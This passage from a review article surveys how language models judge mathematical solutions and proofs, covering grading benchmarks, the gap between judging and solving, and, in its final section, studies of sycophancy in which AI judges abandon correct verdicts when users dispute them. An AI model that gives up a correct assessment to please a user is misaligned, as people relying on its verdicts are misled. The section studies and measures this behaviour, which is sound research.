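4. It revises the solution until it has accepted two versions in a row, or until it has used up its five rounds.

This produced 200 solutions to problems from four competitions. Experts marked a sample of 50, and their marks agreed with the intended ones with a kappa of 0.78. Models scored about 0.07 lower on the handmade solutions than on the generated ones, so the generated ones were somewhat easier to grade.

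Training on the generated solutions improved two Qwen3.5 models, which ran without extended reasoning. With the reference and scheme, kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller model gave 3.2 points too many on average before training and 0.3 too many after. Without the reference and scheme, kappa stayed below 0.10 for both models. Training and test problems came from the same competitions, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with those problems and their schemes.

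A third method, MABGrader, changes how a model arrives at a mark and needs no training. The model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible marks. It then rates how fair each mark is, from 1 to 5. After rating every mark once, it spends its remaining ratings on the marks with the highest value of

average rating + c × √(2 ln t / n)

where the average is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, t is the number of the current round, n is how often the model has rated that mark, and c is a constant (0.25 in the main tests). The second term is larger for marks with few ratings, so the model keeps testing alternatives but concentrates on the most promising ones. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts.

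The comparison below is with a majority vote over 16 attempts, using the prompt from an earlier system called ProofGrader.

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Ospanov and colleagues report an improvement of 26.4%, which is the average of the four relative gains. The best grader did not improve, so the method only brought the three weaker models closer to it. The method also requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, which exist for competitions but not for new research.

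### University-level proofs

Models also accept many faulty proofs at university level. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems in ten fields. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with a small oversight, such as a missing edge case, gets 0.9, while one with a small but real error gets 0.75. A mark of 0.9 or above is a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

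Seven models then marked the same proofs. Under the marking schemes the experts used, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The table shows the results for all seven under stricter schemes, which penalise using advanced theorems without proof.

| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
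| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 67.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 62.3% |

Plain accuracy hides much of this difference (74.9% for Llama, 81.7% for Gemini), because most of the proofs were correct.

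Some of these false acceptances are near misses, since a judge that gives 0.9 to a proof the experts marked 0.75 has passed a failed proof. The judges also had to output a mark before explaining it, so a model without built-in reasoning could not work through the proof first. However, GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama also gave higher marks on average (0.830 and 0.901) than the experts did (0.795).

Gonzalez and colleagues found from the written explanations that experts penalised irrelevant proofs and false premises. Under the experts' scheme, a proof of a different statement can get 0. Model judges, however, often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure or for following the prompt. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, although the correlations were weak (about 0.16 and 0.17). GPT-5.2 Pro did not show this tendency.

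Whether the models marked too high or too low varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama's marks were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen's 0.30. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave marks that were about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in standard complex analysis calculations, while models penalise a valid proof for leaving them out.

More detailed instructions barely changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.69 under the original marking schemes and 0.67 under the stricter ones. The experts never marked by the stricter schemes, so these figures can't show whether the model applied those schemes well. They suggest that it mostly applied its own standard for a good proof, whichever scheme it was given.

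### Valid solutions in an unusual form

Models can also reject a correct solution when it looks unfamiliar. Mazdarani and Toxtli tested this with roundabout solutions to linear equations. Some of these solutions square both sides, which can introduce false answers, so they also check each candidate in the original equation. A program with exact arithmetic confirms which steps are valid, so the labels are not open to dispute.

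ProcessBench made finding the first wrong step a standard test in 2024. Mazdarani and Toxtli ask models for this step as well as a verdict. For both standard and unusual (roundabout) solutions, the table shows how often each model accepted valid ones and how often it found the first error in those that ended in a wrong answer.

| Judge | Valid accepted, standard | Valid accepted, unusual | First error found, standard | First error found, unusual |
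|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.3% | 24.4% | 97.8% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 16.1% | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92.2% | 14.7% | 97.2% | 23.1% |

With unusual solutions, the models' main error is rejecting valid ones. Phi-4-Reasoning rejected 91% of the unusual solutions with a wrong answer, but also 85% of the valid ones. It found the actual error in only 23% of the wrong solutions, so it made most of its correct rejections without identifying the mistake. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models often treat the first unfamiliar step as an error.

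Training helped some models and harmed others. After training on explanations rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash, Phi-4-Reasoning accepted 94% of the valid unusual solutions and found the first error in 91% of the wrong ones. The same training made Qwen3-14B too permissive, and it rejected only 29% of the wrong unusual solutions, down from 68%. Phi-4-Reasoning also became too permissive after simpler training, accepting almost all valid solutions but rejecting only 35% of the wrong ones.

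A majority vote over seven attempts did not fix the original models, because they kept making the same mistake. With voting, GPT-OSS accepted 19% of valid unusual solutions, down from 24%. Voting helped Qwen3-14B after the simpler training, raising the share of wrong unusual solutions in which it found the first error from 46% to 83%. Each training result comes from a single run, and the test covers only linear equations and three fairly small models. The results still show that a model can judge standard solutions almost perfectly and fail to judge easy algebra written in a different form.

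### Checking a proof in parts

A long proof is hard to check partly because a judge has to keep track of many assumptions at once. The method of Barkallah and colleagues, called Pseudo-Formalization, splits the proof into parts that a model can check separately:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, and it names any other modules it relies on. No module may depend on itself through a chain of others, which rules out circular arguments.
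2. The model can compare this version with the original and correct any differences.
3. It checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
4. A further call to the model collects the reported errors and decides which ones matter, according to how strict the user wants the verdict to be.
5. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

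In the Olympiad example, the later lemma is checked alongside the exact premise that S cannot contain both d and −d. This makes the unsupported claim about signs easier to see.

Barkallah and colleagues compared Pseudo-Formalization with asking a model to judge the original proof directly. On Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps with repeated runs, but Pseudo-Formalization raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, it also found considerably more of the errors than direct judging did. The false alarm count on those papers is an upper limit, because some apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody has reported.

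This method requires many more calls to the model, since each run needs a translation, a check of every module and a final decision. The translation can also repair a flaw in the original or introduce a new one. Repeated runs catch more errors but reject more correct proofs. If one run rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, and the runs err independently, at least one of eight runs will reject it about 34% of the time.

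A simpler approach leaves the proof as it is and requires every step to pass. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tried this on model-written proofs of lemmas from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5 wrote proofs of 358 lemmas and accepted 106 of them when it judged each proof as a whole. It accepted only 55 under what appears to be the step-by-step rule. The paper's text describes these results this way, but the table's caption calls them whole-proof judgements.

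Peyronnet and colleagues consider the rule too strict, because judges reject steps for imprecision that a mathematician would ignore. Even if a judge wrongly rejects only 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, a correct proof with 20 steps has only a 67% chance of passing. The rule suits a user who would rather reject correct proofs than accept an incorrect one.

Verdicts on whole proofs depend heavily on the judge. Of the same 120 proofs by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 itself accepted 40.8%, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% and Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8%. At least two of these judges must be wrong about many of the proofs or be applying a different standard. Experts have not checked this batch. In an earlier one, they reviewed 44 proofs and confirmed 67% to 83% of those the judges had accepted, depending on the model. That review covered too few proofs to rank the judges, and it did not estimate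 how many correct proofs they rejected.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a model's verdict by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every statement has one exact meaning and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. This catches gaps that a human or model might overlook.

The main difficulty with checking proofs in Lean is translating them into it. Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries lack much of the material modern research relies on, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. A failed translation is also weak evidence against a proof, since the cause may be the missing material or the translator's lack of skill.

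Gonzalez and colleagues considered Lean for their university-level problems but chose human experts instead. Models at the time often struggled to write Lean proofs at that level, so a test would have measured their skill with Lean as well as their mathematics. A model can also write a valid proof of the wrong statement, such as one weaker than the original. Lean will accept that proof, so someone who understands the mathematics still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem.

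## Whether judging is easier than solving for the same model

Some studies find that models judge solutions better than they produce them, and others find the opposite. Researchers measure this difference, called the generation-verification gap, in more than one way, and the result can depend on which measure they use.

### Two measures of the gap

The simplest measure is the difference between two accuracies:

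accuracy gap = share of verdicts that are right − share of solutions that are right

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much the verdicts help, defining the gap as the improvement in accuracy when the model keeps only the solutions it accepts. This is essentially the verifier gain of Lu and colleagues, with one model as both solver and judge. Both measures use the model's first verdict, but a user's objection can change that verdict and therefore the gap.

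The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, 90 of them correct, and then judges them with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60%.

| | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Rejected | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The model gives 81 + 6 = 87 right verdicts, so its judging accuracy is three points below its solving accuracy. However, 81 of the 85 solutions it accepts (95.3%) are correct, a filtering gain of 5.3 points. Its judgements are therefore clearly useful, even though it is less accurate at judging than at solving.

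If p is the share of correct solutions, the first measure works out as

accuracy gap = (1 − p) × TNR − p × (1 − TPR)

The accuracy gap is the share of solutions the judge rightly rejects minus the share it wrongly rejects (6 − 9 = −3 in the example). A strong solver leaves few wrong solutions to catch, so a modest rate of false rejection is enough to make the gap negative. The filtering gain is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of the correct solutions than of the wrong ones, however good the solver is.

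With a weak solver, the mismatch can go the other way. Suppose only 20 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge has a TPR of 5% and a TNR of 90%. It accepts 1 correct solution and rejects 72 incorrect ones, so its judging accuracy is 73%, which is 53 points above its solving accuracy. But only one of the nine solutions it accepts is correct, so a user would do better to pick from all 100 at random.

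Song and colleagues calculate the gain for each problem separately and then take the average. Otherwise, a judge could appear to improve accuracy just by rejecting more solutions to hard problems. Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 solutions right on an easy problem and 2 of 10 on a hard one. The judge accepts all ten solutions to the easy problem and five to the hard one, one of which is correct. Across both problems, 50% of all solutions are correct, compared with 60% of the accepted ones (9 of 15). But the share stays at 80% for the easy problem and 20% for the hard one, so the judge has not helped to choose between solutions to the same problem.

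They also define a relative gain, which divides each problem's gain by the largest possible gain. If the 100 solutions in the table were all attempts at one problem, the gain would be 5.3 points out of a possible 10, a relative gain of 53%.

### When filtering helps

Song and colleagues measured the gain for seven generations of open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once.

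On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method of judging, although they could solve some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gain rose steadily with the computation used to train the model. The absolute gain showed no such trend, since models that solve more problems have less room to improve.

The results on other tasks were less regular. On 3,610 trivia questions, Qwen2-72B answered 41% correctly but gained less than 0.3 points from filtering, and every smaller Qwen2 model gained less than one point. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, and that judging adds little in either case.

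Song and colleagues also tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Qwen2-72B solved only 8.8% of them, but filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points, to about 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Only the largest models benefited, although a completed grid is easy to check. The researchers suggest that even an easy check takes some reasoning, and that most models' training data contains many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked Sudoku grids.

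### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models are often less accurate at judging than at solving the same tasks. It covers multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The judges were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. Explicit marking criteria made them more accurate. The verdicts may still be useful, since this result only compares two accuracies. The judge in the first table above would also count as worse at judging than at solving.

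Larger differences appear when the final answer gives no clue that anything is wrong. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested nine reasoning models on 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. A judge that only solves the problem and compares answers would accept all of them. The researchers started from sound solutions to school and competition problems, and introduced a flaw in one of four ways:

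- They removed a fact from the problem, so that the solution relies on information nobody gave.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They replaced the working with a circular argument.

The models marked each solution from 0 to 3, and a model counted as catching the flaw if it gave less than full marks. For comparison, the models also solved the original problems, marked the original solutions, and marked solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

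Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. As judges, they each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with a wrong answer. They caught fewer of the solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2% of these, 73 points below its solving accuracy. GPT-5 caught 51.6%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%.

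Some of these failures are plain mistakes. One problem asks how many of 60 toy vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution justified the correct answer, 20, with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, called the terminology unnecessary but gave the solution full marks for "sufficient, correct mathematical reasoning".

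Other cases depend on the marking standard. In one shuffled solution, every calculation was right but the steps were out of order. GPT-5.4 checked all the numbers, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks. This went against its instructions, which included an example of a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 point. A user who only wanted to know whether the mathematics was right might still agree with the verdict. The models caught most of the circular arguments, while many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing ones.

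The comparison also uses a more lenient standard for solving than for judging. A model gets credit for solving a problem if its final answer is right, even if it skips a step, but it gets credit for judging only if it notices the skipped step in someone else's solution. If solving were graded as strictly, the models' solving scores would probably be somewhat lower and the gap smaller.

Sun and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that had already reported a gap in this direction. Both papers use the term "generative AI paradox" in their titles for the idea that a model may not understand what it can create, or may be unable to evaluate what it can solve. They are now mainly of historical interest because they tested much older models.

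### A comparison with people

Sun and colleagues gave 195 American adults similar tasks, using problems from GSM8K. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, a gap of 6.3 points. They spent less time marking than solving. The models, by contrast, wrote more when marking flawed solutions than when solving problems, which suggests that marking was not easy for them.

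A smaller gap does not mean that people are better judges. Claude Fable 5 caught a larger share of flawed solutions than the participants did, on a set that included harder problems, but its gap was larger (at least 11 points) because it solved nearly everything. The participants' accuracy on missing steps was close to chance. Most of the other models caught fewer flaws than the participants, so they differ from people in how well they judge as well as in the size of the gap.

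To test whether a correct final answer misleads the judge, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed to "incorrect", depending on the model. The correct answer had therefore helped these solutions pass. However, the change also introduces a new error, so a model could reject the altered solution without noticing the original flaw.

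Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to score each step, had the same problem. It caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. Sun and colleagues suspect its training labels are part of the cause. Developers often label a step as good if a model that continues from it tends to reach the right answer, and a strong model can often reach it even when an earlier step is missing.

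### Judging a model's own proof steps

Pandit and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence that judging is easier than solving. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote olympiad-level proofs and then judged every step of their own work. For each problem, the researchers compared the share of steps that experts considered correct (the solve rate) with the share on which the model's verdict matched the experts' (the verification rate). For all three models, the verification rate was higher on all but a few problems.

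A model can get a high verification rate without finding any errors. If it accepts every step, it agrees with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. To score higher, it has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. The three models' verification rates generally exceeded the solve rate, so they have some ability to find errors.

That ability varies widely between judges. Experts considered 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct, so a judge that accepted every step would be 58% accurate. The table compares this baseline with the accuracy of four judges that read the steps by all three solvers. Its figures are derived from the balanced accuracies and harmonic means that Pandit and colleagues report.

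| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Accuracy | Points above accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 75% | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 61% | 3 |

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy of 61% is little better than a judge could achieve without reading anything. The judges rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard mathematics problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need a basic level of that ability.

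The way experts labelled the steps also makes judging look easier. They counted any step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a judge that finds the first error can correctly mark many later steps as wrong without finding another error.

More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 proofs were correct throughout. A judge with no mathematical ability could classify 94% of the proofs correctly by rejecting all of them. Compared with the model's solving accuracy of 6%, that would make judging look much easier than solving.

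### Facts that a model has partly learned

For facts, the gap depends on how much the model has read about them. Davidson and colleagues studied this with 150 invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari." They trained eight open models on ten wordings of each fact. After each training pass, they asked the models to supply the fact ("What is the cure?") and to judge true and false versions of it.

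Every model learned to judge a fact before it learned to supply it. With more training, the models usually became good at both and the gap closed, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, kept a gap throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the original facts fell sharply, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. The gap can therefore close and reopen in the same model, depending on its training.

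By contrast, when the researchers replaced an answer in the training statements, the models supplied the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. The new statements contained no indication that the old answer was wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar weakness on weekly music charts. Both were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

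Davidson and colleagues tested the role of exposure in leading models using stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The web covers stock prices most thoroughly and lottery numbers least. Models could neither supply nor judge facts about the least documented events. They could judge but not reliably supply facts about better-documented events, and could do both for the best-documented ones.

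On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. The 34-point difference overstates how much easier judging is, because guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

A simple model puts the two abilities on a common scale. Suppose the judge recognises the truth in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, accepting with probability g. Then

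TPR = k + (1 − k) × g

TNR = k + (1 − k) × (1 − g)

and adding the two gives TPR + TNR − 1 = k. The left side is Youden's J. For the basketball scores it is 0.80 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.68. GPT-5.4 therefore acts as if it recognises 68% of the scores and can supply 50%, a gap of 18 points. Real judges do not simply know or guess, but this comparison is fairer than one that gives half marks for guessing.

These results seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found almost no gain from filtering on trivia questions. The most likely reason is that Song and colleagues' models judged their own answers, while GPT-5.4 judged false answers that the researchers supplied. A model's own wrong answer usually already seems plausible to it. Filtering also can't help if the model never writes the right answer, even if it would recognise that answer. The models in the trivia experiment were also much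 older, which may explain part of the difference.

### What training one ability does to the other

If judging and solving were a single ability, training either one would improve both. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics with three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained two copies of each model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. They rewarded one copy for reaching the right final answer and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions, half of which were correct.

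The table shows each model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions, and its average solving accuracy on six sets of problems.

| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
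| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not make a model a better judge, but learning to judge makes it a better solver. The first claim fits the two smaller models, but training the largest model to solve improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to judge. It is therefore risky to assume that the two skills develop separately in much larger models.

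The table shows that the two kinds of training led to similar solving accuracy, but not how much either improved on the starting model. Chen and colleagues report some of these gains for the smallest model, measuring accuracy by majority vote over many attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. The gain from training to judge is small, but notable because the model earned no reward for solving problems. Training to judge also made solutions shorter, with the largest model using an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 after training to solve.

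One possible explanation is that judging often includes solving. A model trained to judge practices both skills if it works out the answer before giving its verdict, while a model trained to solve can be rewarded without giving a verdict.

A model can nevertheless learn to judge solutions that it cannot produce. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a graph that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can be very hard, but checking a proposed route is easy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of routes in which one was a Hamiltonian cycle and the other was not. The trained model scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs. It produced no valid routes when asked to write them itself, even for graphs it had seen in training.

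This is possible because of how the model scores a route y:

score(y) = β × ln(probability of y after training / probability of y before training)

where β is a fixed positive number. The score depends on how much training has changed the route's probability, not on how high that probability is. Suppose training raises the probability of a valid route from one in a trillion to one in a billion and leaves an invalid route unchanged. The valid route now has a much higher score, but the model will still almost never write it. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin m, while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of e^(m/β).

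The result shows that a small model can learn to tell good solutions from bad ones without learning to solve the problem. Ranking two routes is easier than judging one, though, because exactly one of the two is valid and a guess is right half the time, so Pythia-1B might not reliably judge a single route "correct" or "incorrect". GPT-4, a far larger model without such training, failed at the similarly easy task of checking graph colourings.

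### Where the disagreements come from

Part of the disagreement between these studies is about measurement. By rearranging the formula for the accuracy gap, we can find the solving accuracy at which the gap changes sign:

p = TNR / (TNR + 1 − TPR)

GPT-5 accepts 94% of correct olympiad proof steps and catches 79% of wrong ones. At those rates, judging and solving are equally accurate when the solver gets about 93% of steps right. Judging is more accurate than solving below that level and less accurate above it. Studies of strong solvers on easy problems are therefore more likely to find that judging is worse, while the solvers in Pandit and colleagues' study got 58% of their steps right, which left far more errors for a judge to catch.

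The measure also affects how to read Sun and colleagues' results. GPT-5 caught only 51.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers, at least 43 points below its solving accuracy. But it gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound ones, so filtering by its verdicts would still help. If 90% of a set of right-answer solutions were sound, keeping only those that GPT-5 gave full marks would raise that share to between 94% and 95%.

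Results still differ between tasks when the model and the measure are the same. Qwen2-72B gained 17 points from filtering its Sudoku solutions and almost nothing from filtering its trivia answers. GPT-5 caught nearly all the flawed solutions that reached wrong answers but only about half of those that reached right answers.

The results also depend on the model. Given the same flawed solutions, o1 caught a quarter and Claude Fable 5 caught more than four-fifths, although both were excellent solvers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve how models evaluate reasoning. Training the smallest Qwen2.5 model to judge also raised its judging accuracy by almost 17 points, so a model that judges poorly can improve.

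## What misleading feedback does to a right verdict

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a paper on language models as tutors, gives an example of a user disputing a verdict. A student solves x² = 9 and writes only x = 3, arguing that √9 is 3. The solution is incomplete because −3 also squares to 9, but the student defends it with terms from more advanced mathematics, such as principal roots and branch cuts. In one reply, the tutor concedes that "in those specific frames" x = 3 is correct. In a better reply, the tutor accepts that the terms are valid but maintains that the answer is incomplete.

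Researchers call this kind of concession sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user against what it would otherwise conclude.

### How to measure harmful flips

A basic experiment has four steps:

1. Show the judge a problem with a wrong solution and record its verdict.
2. Keep the cases in which it correctly answers "incorrect".
3. Continue each conversation with a message claiming that the solution is correct.
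4. Ask for the verdict again in the same format and record it.

The harmful flip rate is the share of the kept cases in which the second verdict is "correct". A verdict can change for reasons other than the false claim, so the experiment needs several controls.

Models sometimes change a verdict when asked a second time, even without feedback, so one control is to ask again without any. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay each conversation with only the objection deleted, then subtract the rate of change without the objection from the rate with it. The correction can be large. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

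Comparing misleading feedback with a neutral challenge, such as a request to check the solution again, separates the effect of the false claim from the effect of rechecking. The common challenge "Are you sure?" isn't fully neutral, because it hints at a mistake. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, cites a 2023 experiment, FlipFlop, in which that question alone lowered models' accuracy by 5–25%.

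Truthful feedback tests whether the judge can use a valid correction. The researcher also disputes the judge's wrong verdicts and counts how many it corrects. A judge that never changes its verdict has a harmful flip rate of zero, but it also keeps its wrong verdicts when the feedback is right.

The experiment also needs correct solutions paired with false claims that they are wrong. Without them, a model's general lean towards one answer could be mistaken for firmness or weakness against misleading feedback. Huang and Zhang found such a lean when they asked models yes-or-no questions about whether an action was wrong or, in another version, acceptable. Under pressure, answers shifted clearly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and message, and towards "yes" in only 9. If the final question is "Is the solution correct?", a shift towards "no" would help a judge keep rejecting wrong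 solutions but lead it to stop accepting correct ones.

Comparing two judges can be unfair to the better one, because each is tested only on solutions it judged correctly. The better judge's set will include more subtle errors, where its verdict may be easier to overturn. Comparing the judges on solutions that both judged correctly avoids this problem. Asking for the first wrong step also helps, since a judge can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason, as Mazdarani and Toxtli found with unusual algebra.

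### Why accuracy can fall even when a judge corrects its mistakes

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 170 of 200 solutions, and a user then contradicts every verdict. The objections are false for the 170 right verdicts and true for the 30 wrong ones.

| First verdict | Kept | Changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 122 | 48 | 170 |
| Wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 131 | 69 | 200 |

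The judge changes 48 of its 170 right verdicts to wrong ones, a harmful flip rate of 28.2%, and corrects 21 of its 30 wrong verdicts, or 70%. It ends with 122 + 21 = 143 right verdicts. Although it changes wrong verdicts at a much higher rate than right ones, its accuracy falls from 85% to 71.5% because it started with far more right verdicts.

If a is the share of disputed verdicts that were right, h the harmful flip rate and c the correction rate, then

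change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × h

Accuracy stays the same when a = c / (c + h), which is about 71% in this example. With the same two rates, contradicting every verdict would raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to about 71%. Real users dispute only some verdicts, so the effect of their objections depends on how often the disputed verdicts were wrong.

An experiment that keeps only right verdicts sets a to 1, so the change in accuracy becomes −h. Accuracy starts at 100% and can't rise, however good the judge is at correcting its mistakes. In the example, it would fall to 71.8%, and the 21 corrections would not appear in the results. For its longer conversations, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) keeps only the medical questions that the model first answered correctly, then challenges each answer with a false claim. This design is reasonable for counting harmful flips, but it can't show whether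 feedback makes a model more or less accurate overall.

Counting every change as a failure is the opposite mistake. In the example, 69 of 200 verdicts changed (34.5%), but 21 of those changes were improvements. For this reason, Huang and Zhang criticise the common practice of giving each model a single flip rate. The repeat without feedback also helps estimate how many harmful flips the false objections caused. If it had overturned 8 of the right verdicts, the objections would account for only about 40 of the 48 harmful flips.

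### Disputed verdicts on other people's work

In *Jagged Judges*, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google judged other people's texts on questions such as whether they were unsafe, toxic or written by AI. Each model then received up to ten messages disputing its first verdict. The messages expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, claimed expert authority or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In another version, a second model wrote each message in response to the judge's last reply.

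When nothing challenged their verdicts, models changed only 2–9% of them, depending on the model, after the prompt was repeated or slightly reworded. Models differed much more in how they responded to a single scripted challenge. On average, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 26%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7% and Grok 4.1 changed 9%. A model's consistency without a challenge poorly predicted how it would respond to one. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model on repeats, but it was the fourth most likely to change its verdict over a longer exchange.

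On the tasks with known labels, most changes moved away from the right verdict, including 56–63% of those after scripted messages and 70% of those after adapted messages. *Jagged Judges* concludes that deference to the user outweighs accurate reassessment. The figures show that pressure did more harm than good overall, but not that the judges couldn't tell good objections from bad ones. If a judge with 80% accuracy changed disputed verdicts at random, about 80% of the changes would be harmful. In the worked example, 70% of the changes were harmful even though the judge was two and a half times as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a right one.

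The researchers chose borderline texts, which raised the rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the rates for scripted messages were 5 to 13 points lower. The researchers did not include worked solutions, and they list mathematical verification among the tasks on which judges might behave differently. An arithmetic error is usually easier to prove than the authorship of a text, so a judge of solutions has a better chance of defending its verdict with evidence.

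In *When AI reviews science* (2026), a study of automated peer review, an AI referee criticised papers and then read a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. The referee then raised the scores of 81% of the papers and lowered none. The increase was about as large for rejected papers as for those in the top category. A rebuttal without new evidence is a poor reason to raise a score, but a paper has no single right score, so the experiment can't show how often a right verdict became a wrong one.

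*ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers performed worse after rounds of author rebuttal, and suggested excessive deference as a possible cause. The decline is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because a rebuttal can contain valid points and the longer discussion could harm performance in other ways.

A user can also influence a verdict before the judge gives one. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) put misleading cues in prompts that asked models to look for code smells, which are signs of poor design in a program. Models changed up to 72% of their decisions when the same code was presented with different wording. In some cases, they agreed with the misleading cue more than 90% of the time. Because the cues came before any verdict, these rates measure the effect of suggestion rather than of a later objection.

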